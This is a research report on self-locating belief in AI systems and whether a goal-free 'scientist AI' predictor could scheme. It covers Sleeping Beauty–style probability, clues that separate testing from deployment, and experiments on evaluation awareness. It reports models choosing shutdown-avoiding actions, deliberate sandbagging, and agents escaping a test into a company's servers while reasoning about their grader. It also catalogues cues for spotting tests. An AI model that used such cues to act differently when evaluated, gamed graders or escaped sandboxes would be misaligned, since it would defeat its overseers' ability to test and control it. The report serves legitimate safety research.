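In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Adam Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a letter. Its senders, who never lie, write that they have built a replica of the base and put a duplicate of him in it. The duplicate has exactly the same experiences, including reading the letter, and will be tortured unless he surrenders. Dr. Evil remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, but the duplicate seems to remember this too. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

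Under Elga's general principle, Indifference, similar centred worlds deserve equal probability. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the individuals marked in them couldn't tell their situations apart. Without the restriction to a single possible world, people would have to think it just as likely that they were brains in vats, fed false experiences in some other possible world, a conclusion Elga calls absurd. For a network, the closest equivalent of indistinguishable experience is receiving the same input and processing it in the same way.

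Elga defends the principle by imagining that researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. They let only Al wake if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing relevant to the toss and should still give heads a probability of 10%. Together with two less controversial premises, this implies that if both men woke, Al should think he was equally likely to be either man.

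Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that the argument is circular. Suppose Al would be 90% confident of being Al if both men woke. When he learns that only one of them has woken, the remaining possibilities are heads and being Al (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09) or tails and being the duplicate (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). These are equally likely, so he should raise his probability for heads to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he initially thought he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga told Azhar and his colleagues by email that the disputed step could be taken as a premise. They don't find that premise compelling, but they accept equal probabilities as a reasonable default.

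Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects even the default of equal probabilities. A roulette player has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability, but Weatherson thinks that not knowing who you are is no such reason. He would represent that ignorance with a range of probabilities, perhaps as wide as 0 to 1. On his view, a network that couldn't tell whether it was in training, testing or deployment might have no precise probability to report.

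### Counting the runs

Suppose the network processes a certain kind of question 1,000,000 times in training, 10,000 times in testing and 9,000,000 times in deployment. Its information includes these totals but nothing that distinguishes one run from another. Indifference gives every run the same probability, so the probability of being in testing is 10,000 / 10,010,000, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose the question comes with a list of possible answers, and that such lists accompany 40% of test questions but only 2% of questions in training and deployment. The network should then count only the runs that include such a list.

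| Stage | All runs | Share | Runs with a list of answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000,000 | 9.99% | 20,000 | 9.80% |
| Testing | 10,000 | 0.10% | 4,000 | 1.96% |
| Deployment | 9,000,000 | 89.91% | 180,000 | 88.24% |

The feature is 20 times as common in tests, so it raises the odds of testing from 1:1,000 to 20:1,000, a probability of about 2%. A second, independent feature of the same strength would raise the probability to 29%, and a third would raise it to 89%. Real features often occur together, and in that case each one adds less. For example, a list of answers and a formal tone may both come from the same exam paper.

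Counting lets people change the probabilities by adding copies, an odd consequence that bothered Elga. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same mental state as him and all facing torture if they surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of them and refuse to surrender. His enemies could respond by making thousands of brains of their own. Similarly, a developer who ran the test questions another 90 million times would raise the network's probability of being in testing from 0.1% to 90%, without changing any single run.

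### What to count

Runs may not be the right thing to count. *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, proposes that people should reason as if their present "observer-moment", a brief stretch of an observer's existence, were a random sample from a suitable class of such moments. For example, if a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, at any moment he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room. The chapter suggests measuring observer-moments by the amount of thought and experience they contain, so a mind running on a faster computer would have more of them per second.

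A network has several possible measures, and they give different answers:

- By calendar time, a network that spends three months in training, one in testing and twenty in deployment has a 4% probability of being in testing.
- By computation, the probability is about 0.08% if each training run takes three times as much work as a run in the other stages.
- Training keeps changing the weights, so most training runs arguably belong to earlier networks. Counting only runs of the finished network removes training from the total and gives testing 0.11%.
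- An operator might save answers and reuse them when customers repeat a question. If the 9,000,000 deployed questions then needed only 100,000 runs, the probability of testing would be 0.9%.

Without further clues, testing is improbable on every measure. But if a clue multiplied the odds of testing by 20, the probability of testing would be about 1.6% for a network that weighted the stages by computation and 47% for one that weighted them by months.

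### When the number of runs is uncertain

During training, nobody knows how often customers will use the finished network, or whether the developers will release it. Indifference doesn't determine how to divide probability between worlds with and without a release. The dispute over how to do this centres on the Sleeping Beauty problem.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. They then give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and she goes back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows this procedure. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

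In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) argues that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes. She could be in one of three positions: Monday with heads, Monday with tails, or Tuesday with tails. The two tails positions belong to the same world and feel the same, so she should give them equal probability. If she learned that it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because the researchers could wait until that evening to toss the coin without changing the experiment. The two Monday positions are therefore also equally probable, so each of the three has a probability of 1/3.

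David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty knew all along that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change her probability for heads. But if she then learns that it is Monday, she should raise that probability to 2/3.

Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argues against both. If Beauty's waking is evidence for tails, then existing is evidence for any theory on which there are many observers like oneself. In his example, physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them that they don't need to run an experiment, because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times as likely to be true.

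Bostrom argues against Lewis with a case in which Beauty will wake on a million further days unless a coin lands heads ten times in a row. On Monday, someone tells her what day it is and offers her a bet that pays $1,000 for ten heads and costs her $100,000 otherwise. By Lewis's reasoning, she should be 99.8% sure of ten heads, although the chance of that is less than one in a thousand, and so she should accept the bet.

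*A challenge for halfers* raises a different problem for the answer 1/2. Each time Beauty wakes, she notices some detail, such as the weather. If she wakes twice, she is more likely to see any particular kind of weather at some point, so the detail favours tails and should move her towards 1/3. Since any detail would have this effect, it seems irrational for her to wait until she has looked before changing her answer. The same objection would apply to a network, because nearly every real question contains incidental details.

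Bostrom himself proposes that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. This appears to violate Bayes' rule. He replies that learning the day puts her in a new position, as someone who knows it is Monday, so the usual calculation doesn't apply. His answer falls to 5/12 if the researchers run the experiment twice, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of repetitions grows.

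To apply these rules to the network, suppose a fair coin toss after testing decides whether the developers release it. There will be 1,010,000 runs if they cancel and 10,010,000 if they release it, and the extra 9,000,000 are deployment runs. Elga's reasoning gives all 11,020,000 possible runs the same probability, so the probability that the current run is in deployment is 9,000,000 / 11,020,000, or 82%. Lewis's reasoning gives each outcome of the toss a probability of one half, then divides that half equally among the runs in that outcome, so the probability is 45%.

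| Rule | Deployment | Testing | Developers release the network | The same, once the network learns that it is not yet in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elga | 82% | 0.18% | 91% | 50% |
| Lewis | 45% | 0.55% | 50% | 9% |
| Bostrom | 45% | 0.55% | 50% | 50% |

The last two columns concern a general statement, "the developers release the network", which the Predictor might have to assess in training. If the data show that a fair coin will decide, the posterior probability of this statement is 50%, no matter who is answering. Training would therefore penalize a network that followed Elga's rule and answered 91%, or one that followed Lewis's rule and answered 9% whenever the question showed that the release had not yet happened. This discourages a network from letting beliefs about its own position change its general forecasts, but it doesn't settle which rule the network should use to estimate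 that position.

### The same question gets the same answer

Like the 2025 design, the Predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions, which Bengio and colleagues call statelessness. So if the network assigned some probability to being in a test, then once training had fixed its weights, it would assign the same probability every time it received the same input.

This gives a reason to count runs that doesn't depend on Elga's argument about Al. Suppose someone asked the finished network "Is this a test?" in 10,010,000 identical runs, of which 10,000 were tests, and penalized it each time by the squared difference between its answer and the truth. The network has to give the same number every time, so the answer with the lowest total penalty is the actual frequency of tests, about 0.1%. Weatherson's objection is much weaker here because the result is simple arithmetic.

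But the result assumes that every run counts equally. When the number of runs depends on a coin toss, whether a network should follow Elga's rule or Lewis's depends on the scoring method. It should follow Elga's if it minimizes its expected total penalty, and Lewis's if it minimizes its expected average penalty per run.

A stateless network can respond to its stage only if something differs in the input or in how the developers run it. Several features of the input could differ:

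- The context may include a record dated after data collection ended. Such a record could not come from the dataset, so it practically rules out training unless the developers invent future records for practice. It barely helps to separate testing from deployment, because both happen later.
- Test writers tend to choose questions whose answers they can check, while customers mostly ask about things they don't know.
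- The scaffold asks about the harm an answer might do before releasing it. A test of the Predictor alone might include few such questions.
- Artificial examples in which a forecast changes the outcome would be common in training but rare among customers' questions.
- Customers' questions may contain spelling mistakes, email signatures and other clutter that developers remove from tests.

Developers can reduce most of these differences, for example by testing the network on real customers' questions. They would also have to run it the same way in each stage. Dropout is usually active only in training, and many developers round a network's weights before release to save computation, which changes its answers slightly. Two runs on the same question may also give slightly different numbers, because the Predictor can average over explanations that the Explainer samples. This random variation carries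 no information about the stage unless developers sample more explanations in one stage than in another.

### A statement that is always true in training

Even if the input contains good clues, a network may not learn to use them. The statement "this question is being processed in training" is true every time the network trains on it. A network that always gives it a probability of 1 is therefore never penalized, so training does not teach it to use the clues. The same answer would be wrong every time after release.

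Training would even penalize the answer obtained by counting runs. In the example with known totals, a network that couldn't tell its runs apart should give "this question is being processed in training" a probability of about 10%. But it is scored only on training runs, where the squared penalty is 0.81 for that answer and 0 for an answer of 1. Bostrom notes that if Beauty knew she would be offered a bet only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer. The network can't make a similar inference from being scored, because the scoring happens after it answers.

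A network might instead learn to affirm the statement only when it detects something typical of training, such as dropout. This rule would give better answers after release, but both rules score perfectly in training. Which one the network learns therefore depends on the training method, and always answering yes is the simpler rule.

Developers could discover the mistake in testing, but it would be awkward to correct. If they added the statement "this question is being processed in testing" to the training data and marked it as true, it would be false during the training run itself. If they marked it as false, the network would learn to label it false everywhere, including in tests, where it is true.

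The 2026 design avoids this problem because a valid statement can't refer to "this question". A valid version might be "LawZero processed question 512 in training version 3 on 4 May 2027", which stays true after release. The problem could still arise through conversion errors, or in a guardrail built from an existing language model.

Developers who wanted a network to recognize its stage could train it on questions from an earlier version's testing and deployment, each labeled with the stage it came from. The network could learn which clues go with which stage, and it would probably identify its stage correctly most of the time after release. While it was learning, however, every label would be wrong about its current stage, because it would be in training rather than testing or deployment.

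## What do experiments on language models show about recognising oneself and one's stage?

LawZero has not finished a full-scale Predictor, so the evidence about self-location comes from language models. Many of these will write that they are AI models, and some correctly write that someone is testing them. A model may write such a sentence because its training data contained many like it, because the text in front of it has signs of a test that an outsider could also notice, or because it represents itself as the thing being tested. It has a self-locating belief only in the last case, and the sentence alone does not show which case applies.

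*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, calls a model's understanding first-party if the model can use what it knows about evaluations to behave differently when it is being evaluated itself. But a model could do that just by reacting to the wording of test questions, which requires no more self-location than Cappelen and Dever's robot has.

### Acting on descriptions of AI systems

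In an early experiment, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained language models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots. The models later behaved as described, without examples of the behaviour in the prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) cites this as evidence that models can reason about their own situation. But the chatbots did not exist, so any model that believed it was one of them would have been wrong. The experiment shows that a model can turn a description into behaviour.

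*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) looked for a similar effect from ordinary text about AI. It compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, that differed in their training text about AI. One was trained on unfiltered web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the data. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, misbehaving in one model's documents and behaving well in the other's.

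The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. One action in each was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose that action before they were trained at all as assistants. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

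| What the model read about AI | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues could train each model only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, but it is unlikely to explain the last row. The effect also persisted after the models were trained as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text.

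This result gives some support to LawZero's worry that a model may imitate the AI systems it reads about. But it is only weak evidence about self-location, because the prompt told each model that it was an AI assistant. Tice and colleagues describe the scenarios as measuring how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. A person who had read the same documents could make that prediction, and so could a Predictor. To test whether a model applies what it has read about AI to itself, researchers have to leave out of the prompt the statement that it is an AI assistant.

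### Where "I am an AI" comes from

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced first-person sentences about being an AI back through training. Šekrst used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published versions saved during training. Pythia's training text dates from before chatbot conversations became common online, while OLMo 2's includes some of these conversations. She gave the same forty items to versions from 66 points in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. She also gave them to OLMo 2 after each later stage.

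In one part of the test, the models continued passages that raised questions about inner life, either directly or through a story in which someone asks a chatbot. The smaller Pythia model produced 42,500 continuations, usually in the voice of a human, such as someone talking about meditation or replying to a reporter. "I" appeared to be an AI in only 62 of them. Šekrst read all 62 and judged every one accidental.

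OLMo 2 knew much more about AI. At this stage it mentioned AI systems in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It rarely wrote as an AI system, and 74% of the cases where it did came from the story about a chatbot. When the passage included the question directly, it wrote as an AI system in 0.8% of continuations. This behaviour had appeared by 147 billion training tokens and, after levelling off, became no more common up to 4 trillion. The model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, which is general knowledge in the sense used here.

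This changed when the developers trained OLMo 2 on example dialogues between a user and an assistant. The dialogues came to only about 0.65 billion tokens, compared with the 4 trillion it had already been trained on, but they contained the phrase "as an AI language model" about 2,700 times per billion tokens. The rate was 0.28 per billion in the collection that Šekrst used as a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and the phrase never occurs in Pythia's 383 billion tokens.

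Šekrst expected OLMo 2 to pick up the assistant's manner of speaking from the web, and was surprised that it didn't. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model wrote in the first person as an AI. In chat format, the prompt included the special markers that show whose turn it is.

| | End of pretraining | After example dialogues | After training on preferred answers | Released model |
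|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat format | – | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Plain text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |

In each of the last three columns, both figures come from the same weights. Removing the turn markers was enough to eliminate most of the model's talk of being an AI, so the chat training seems to have taught it largely how an assistant speaks when the format indicates that an assistant is speaking. The model could still have a belief about itself that it expresses only in that format, but these results give no particular reason to think so.

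The released model's account of itself was also unstable. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with river walks and morning birdsong. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers when asked plainly, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. The diary is the better evidence about self-location, because a system might know exactly which system it was and still have no settled view on whether it was conscious.

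These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 1.4 billion weights. Šekrst accepts that a leading company's assistant, after far more chat training, might write its diary as an AI without being told to. She also cites DeTure, who studied 115 models from more than 25 providers and found that denying consciousness was a stable trained policy, so the trained answers, at least, are not limited to small models.

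A cleaner test would use a model that had never read about AI. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model close to this, with 7.24 billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. If it described itself as a trained network, it could hardly be repeating what it had read. However, the researchers tested its command of language and its knowledge of historical events, but not what it takes itself to be.

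Keeping later information out was difficult. Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes from the scans. They point out that another team's model, supposedly limited to text from before 1931, could name the American president of 1936. Example dialogues would have brought modern knowledge back in, so Luo and colleagues took the assistant's answers from old documents. Anyone who tried to keep a scientist AI ignorant of AI systems would have the same difficulty, and the system would no longer be useful for AI safety research.

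### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known attempt to measure such self-knowledge is the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024). It includes questions about what a model can do, whether it recognises its own writing and which stage a text probably belongs to. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted several of these tasks for a larger set of 14,381 questions and tested 18 language models, most from 2024 and 2025.

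In one question, the model must choose the more viable plan for it to persuade someone: responding thoughtfully to their messages, or relying on its charm, wit and beauty. Models scored on average 62% above chance on the task that includes this question. To answer correctly, it is enough to have learned from chat training that the question is addressed to a language model, and from general reading that language models have no looks.

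The stage-judgement task comes closest to the subject of this report. The model reads a text and has to say, for example, whether its answer would probably feed into an evaluation of its capabilities. The expected reply depends on the text, so an exam question points to testing and a casual request for help points to deployment. But the model is in testing for every item, because researchers are running a benchmark. A model that reported its actual stage every time, whatever the text, would be correct but score poorly.

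Li and colleagues also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people, divided equally among engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The best model scored 66.8 overall and the engineers 66.7, while the middle-ranked model scored 57.9. Stage judgement was the only ability compared on which even the middle-ranked model did better than the people. Since the people had no training, testing or deployment stage of their own to recognise, presumably they and the models were both sorting texts by type, and the models had read far more exam questions.

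*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that might help an AI escape human control, and is sceptical of this kind of research. Three of the reviewers separately judged whether each study measured what it was meant to, how much of the property it covered and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

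Situational awareness was the only property they thought the evidence counted against, and they rated it "weakly implausible". Two studies favoured it, but neither could separate self-knowledge from memorization, and the study with the strongest methods counted against it. Stricter scoring would change the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible".

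Memorisation is a problem because developers can train a model to state its name, its maker and the date of its latest training data. A model that gets these right may be reciting them. Perry's amnesiac in the library could likewise have learned his own biography by heart. The review is less helpful on what current models can do, since it covers systems only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also stress that their ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

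### Telling tests from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a conversation transcript and ask whether it was an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* reports that models tested this way distinguished evaluations from real conversations very well.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, a systematic 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found that models were reasonably good at telling which conversations were real, and that their judgements of how authentic a scenario was agreed closely with people's. The signs of a test included vocabulary specific to evaluations, a tool for submitting answers and an unusually formal tone. However, a model judging a finished transcript is, like the human raters, classifying somebody else's conversation, and it could do this perfectly without any view about whether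 its own conversation was real.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking a model whether something is a test suggests to it that it is being tested. They therefore looked inside Meta's Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, for a difference between its internal activity on test-like prompts and on real ones. They used a linear probe, which multiplies each internal signal by a fixed number and adds the results to give each prompt a single score.

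The researchers built 480 probes, one for each combination of six sets of contrasting examples and 80 layers of the network. They kept the probe from each set that did best on the stage questions in the Situational Awareness Dataset. For further work, they chose one based on pairs of short statements about being or not being in an evaluation. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, this probe scored them in the right order about 82% of the time. The figure was 52% for a random probe, 58% for a rule based on prompt length, and 60% for a rule based on the number of special characters.

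The 82% is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the layer using the same questions, though the probe also did well on several other collections of prompts. On four sets of prompts that safety researchers use to study deception, it classed 37% of one set as test-like and between 81% and 100% of each of the other three. It also mistook some real users' mathematical questions for tests. These questions resembled exam problems, and the model's activity on them looked like its activity on a test.

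So something in the model's internal activity separates tests from real use, and prompt length alone does not explain it. The probe can't show whether that something means "I am being tested" or "this is the kind of text found in tests". Nguyen and colleagues ran a further experiment that suggests caution about the first reading. They told the model to do badly on purpose in a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then pushed its internal activity along the directions the probes had found. This should have made a difference if the model had been basing its behaviour on a belief stored there, but it restored less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt restored 83%, perhaps because it changed how the model represented its situation, or perhaps only because it competed with the instruction to do badly.

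Reports on newer models go further, and Fornasiere and colleagues collect several in the latest version of their paper on interference. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". In September it described most long coding tasks at the start of one phase of training as "grader aware", which presumably means the model took account of the program that would score its work. Agents built on an OpenAI model were reasoning about how to satisfy the program grading a cybersecurity test when they broke out of the test and into the servers of the company Hugging Face.

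These agents did more than sort texts, because they connected the presence of a grader with their own task and adjusted their plans, which is much of what a self-locating belief does in a person. They may have learned about the grader from the task, so the cases don't show that a model can work out its stage from faint clues. Still, they make it hard to deny that language models sometimes act on information about their own stage. But the training phase Anthropic describes, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for the results of what it does, so a model in that phase gains directly from knowing who is scoring it.

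### Noticing interference with one's own activity

The experiments described so far all depend on clues in the text. LawZero's study of dropout and random noise, by Fornasiere and colleagues, instead changes the network's internal activity while it processes unaltered text. The researchers tested eight models from six families, with between 8 and 36 billion weights.

In the first task, the researchers gave a model two sentences, interfered with its processing of one, and asked which one they had interfered with. Once the interference was strong enough, every model answered correctly about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. To check that the interference did not make the model choose that sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked other questions, such as which sentence was about animals. At the same strengths, the models still got at least 95% of these right.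 For most models, the researchers also ruled out the explanation that the altered sentence merely seemed less probable.

Next they showed the models one sentence and asked whether anything had been done to it. With no interference, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest interference that still let a model answer simple questions, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. Naming the type of interference was much harder, and only two models, both from the Qwen family, got steadily better at it as both types grew stronger.

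One of these two, Qwen3-32B, at first answered "dropout" almost regardless of which type of interference the researchers had used. When they offered "masking" and "jitter" as the choices instead, it correctly identified strong noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern. The two Qwen models also learned more slowly from examples with the correct labels swapped. Both results suggest that the models had connected the type of interference with the meaning of the word.

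Of all the experiments, this one provides the best evidence that a model can report something about itself that isn't in the text, because an outsider who read only the prompt could not have answered. The models' reports were still far from identifying a stage. No model was shown to conclude that it was in training, and the researchers had directed the models' attention to the question.

The conditions also differed from real training. The researchers altered one sentence and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so there was normal activity to compare it with. During training, dropout usually affects the whole text. Dropout is also no longer universal, although Fornasiere and colleagues mention Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as a recent large model trained with it.

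One of the eight models, Olmo 3.1, has published versions from each stage of its training. The version from the end of pretraining could already locate the interference more often than chance, and later versions were right more than 95% of the time. When shown only one sentence, though, the early version did no better than guessing. A rough sensitivity to interference thus seems to come from learning to continue text, while the ability to answer questions about it seems to develop mostly afterwards.

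Developers can also train models to make such reports. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, works partly with models that divide each layer into many small networks, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. He asks one model with 256 experts per layer which expert a certain layer ranked highest for a certain word. The question has a definite answer, and a guess would rarely be right. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to answer it, because the training data doesn't include the model's own internal activity. With suitable training, models learned to answer several questions of this kind without losing other abilities.

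These reports are self-knowledge in a narrow sense. Geiping compares them to a person's sense of where their arm is and distinguishes them from introspection, on which the evidence is divided. Some studies he cites found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, while another found that they had no special access to their own knowledge of language. A model that could name the busiest expert in layer 17 might still be unable to tell whether it was being tested.

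### Would a scientist AI behave the same way?

In Šekrst's models, chat training turned knowledge about AI into first-person speech, and a Predictor trained from scratch would have no such training. After contextualization, it would never have to supply an assistant's next line, or even continue a story about a chatbot. If her results carry over, a Predictor should resemble OLMo 2 before its chat training, with a good deal of third-person knowledge about AI systems and little tendency to speak as one.

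That is a long extrapolation, because her models are small and she treats the findings as specific to how their developers trained them. More importantly, she measured what models write, and a Predictor would write no first-person sentences regardless of what it represented internally. From the comparison we can conclude only that a Predictor would probably lack the habit of saying "I am an AI", not what it would represent about itself.

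The ability to classify texts should carry over well. A Predictor that learned from published evaluations should estimate accurately whether a named conversation was part of one. The same skill might make its internal activity differ between test-like and ordinary questions, as Nguyen and colleagues found in Llama. The scaffold would weaken some of the clues by removing differences in layout and tone between questions. Differences in subject matter would remain, including the difference between problems that look like exam questions and problems that don't, which misled the probe.

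Sensitivity to interference is also likely to carry over to a Predictor if the developers use dropout, since it depends more on how a network processes its input than on whether the text is written in the first person. Olmo 3.1 acquired some of this sensitivity before any training as an assistant. It's less clear that a Predictor would learn to connect it with words. The 2026 design includes no questions such as "was your activity disturbed just now?", so a Predictor would have no occasion to learn the answer.

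Geiping's work suggests a further obstacle. He argues that a model should learn from labels that describe its internal state at the time it trains on them. If training has changed the weights since the labels were made, the model can succeed only by inferring the answer from the text. The Predictor learns only from a dataset fixed in advance, so any record of a Predictor's internal activity in that dataset would have to come from an earlier network. Training on such records would therefore encourage third-person inference about Predictors. The fixed dataset would also rule out the most effective known way of teaching a network to report on itself.

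In *The Reasoning Trap*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite expectation, that self-knowledge will arrive with intelligence. They argue that the rules of logic are the same whether a system reasons about chemistry or about itself, so better general reasoning must also improve its reasoning about its own nature and circumstances. They offer no experiments, but they are right about the rules of logic, and a capable scientist AI would be a good reasoner.

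In one of Sahoo and colleagues' examples, a model starts from the premises that systems trained on human feedback give answers people prefer, and that "I consistently produce" such answers. It concludes that it was probably trained on human feedback. The second premise is already about the model itself, and their main theorem explicitly assumes that the system starts with some premises of this kind. They consider this assumption established for leading language models, but whether it holds for a Predictor is the question here. If a Predictor reasoned from general premises alone, it could know a great deal about the world and still not know which system it was, like Lewis's gods.

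All of this changes if developers start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues do not do so in the 2026 design, but they suggest taking a pretrained model, training it further on contextualized data with the new objective, and comparing its safety and accuracy with those of other systems. These experiments would be much cheaper than training a large Predictor from scratch, and a sensible way to test whether the method reduces imitation.

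Experiments on a chatbot retrained as a Predictor would be hard to interpret as tests of self-location. Any signs that the model identified itself might be left over from its earlier training, and a lack of signs might only reflect the new format. When Šekrst removed the turn markers, OLMo 2 stopped describing itself as an AI in most cases, although its weights had not changed. A Predictor made from a chatbot could stop describing itself for the same reason and still keep whatever the chatbot had learned.

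Starting from a fully pretrained model with no chat training would avoid part of the problem. Šekrst's evidence suggests that such a model rarely speaks as an AI, though training text from 2026 presumably contains far more chatbot conversations than OLMo 2's did. The model could still be sensitive to interference, as Olmo 3.1 was at the same stage.

The choice of starting point matters most for LawZero's first guardrail. If the language model it was built from could recognise tests, the developers would have to assume the guardrail could too until they showed otherwise.

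## Does a predictor without goals become unsafe if it locates itself?

Two arguments support the claim that a scientist AI would not scheme, that is, behave well in tests in order to do something else after release. The first is that the system doesn't know its own situation, so it can't tell when it would benefit from behaving well. The second is that the system has no preferences about the effects of its answers, so it would have no reason to scheme even if it knew its situation perfectly.

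If a scientist AI is safe only because it doesn't know which system it is, self-location would remove that protection. Self-location would matter much less if the AI is safe because it has no stake in what happens. Similarly, a blind trust protects a government minister from conflicts of interest only until someone reveals which shares the trust holds, but a minister who owns no shares can safely learn everything about the market.

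### Which argument the designers rely on

The 2025 proposal uses both arguments, often side by side. Its claim that the system has no situational awareness is part of the argument from ignorance, as is its advice to ask the AI questions that don't refer to it. But when Bengio and colleagues discuss how agency might emerge by accident, they begin with the argument from disinterest. An AI trained by reinforcement learning can gain reward by changing the world, whereas the scientist AI's training only adjusts the network's parameters to fit a dataset that its answers can't change.

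Even a reward for accuracy could give a system an incentive to influence events. Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI trained to be accurate over the long term might learn to make the world more predictable. They also consider whether training in a simulated world could teach similar behavior. They reply that the Scientist AI considers several hypotheses at once and answers questions of every kind, not only how to reach a goal. They add that its lack of lasting memory helps it avoid situational awareness, so their argument again relies partly on what the system doesn't know about its own situation.

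The 2026 paper relies almost entirely on the Predictor's disinterest. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own released answers, at least under a third-person name, so they can't rely on it knowing nothing about those answers. They mention its lack of memory only as a further protection against strategies that need memory. No premise of their safety theorem concerns what the Predictor knows about itself. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, likewise describes a system that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

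Fornasiere and colleagues explain that, on this view, the danger is that a network acquires goals partway through training. A network with random weights has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal scientist that training aims at.

### What consequence-invariant training rules out

The main safeguard is consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the training process may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor based on the actual, predicted or desired effects of its answers. This rule applies to choosing which saved version to keep as well as to adjusting the weights.

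The bank whose depositors respond gradually to a forecast shows why the choice of version matters. Suppose LawZero released two versions for a trial month and kept the one with the lower average squared error. A version that calmed depositors by publishing a forecast of 0 would have a lower expected error than one that published the consistent forecast. The trial would select the version that influenced events, although nobody intended it to. Bengio and colleagues therefore let developers choose between versions only by measures that depend on the fixed data.

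Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast harm, including harm from its own answers. They may also add records of what happened after a release to the dataset for a later version. But under the definition, the results of deployment must not influence the selection of future Predictors, and a company would find this rule hard to follow strictly. If it continued one line of Predictors and dropped another because customers preferred the first, it would slowly be selecting for consequences.

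In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes the misbehaviour of current AI agents to two parts of their training that his design leaves out: imitation of text by people who were pursuing goals, and reinforcement learning, after which a system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. A guardrail made from an existing language model would start with the effects of both.

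The 2026 paper also states the requirement formally, using symmetry. Some relabellings of possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, leave the past unchanged and don't affect the prior. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with the number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for an upward move comes true. If the number starts at 0, a Predictor could steer it towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. A mirror-image Predictor would steer it towards −10. Nothing in the past favours either Predictor, so training must treat them alike.

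A Predictor that had this symmetry itself could not steer the number to +10. If it forecast a 75% chance of an upward move at +3, it would have to forecast 25% at −3, which would push the number away from the target. It could still pull the number back towards 0, because that rule stays the same when positive and negative are swapped. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

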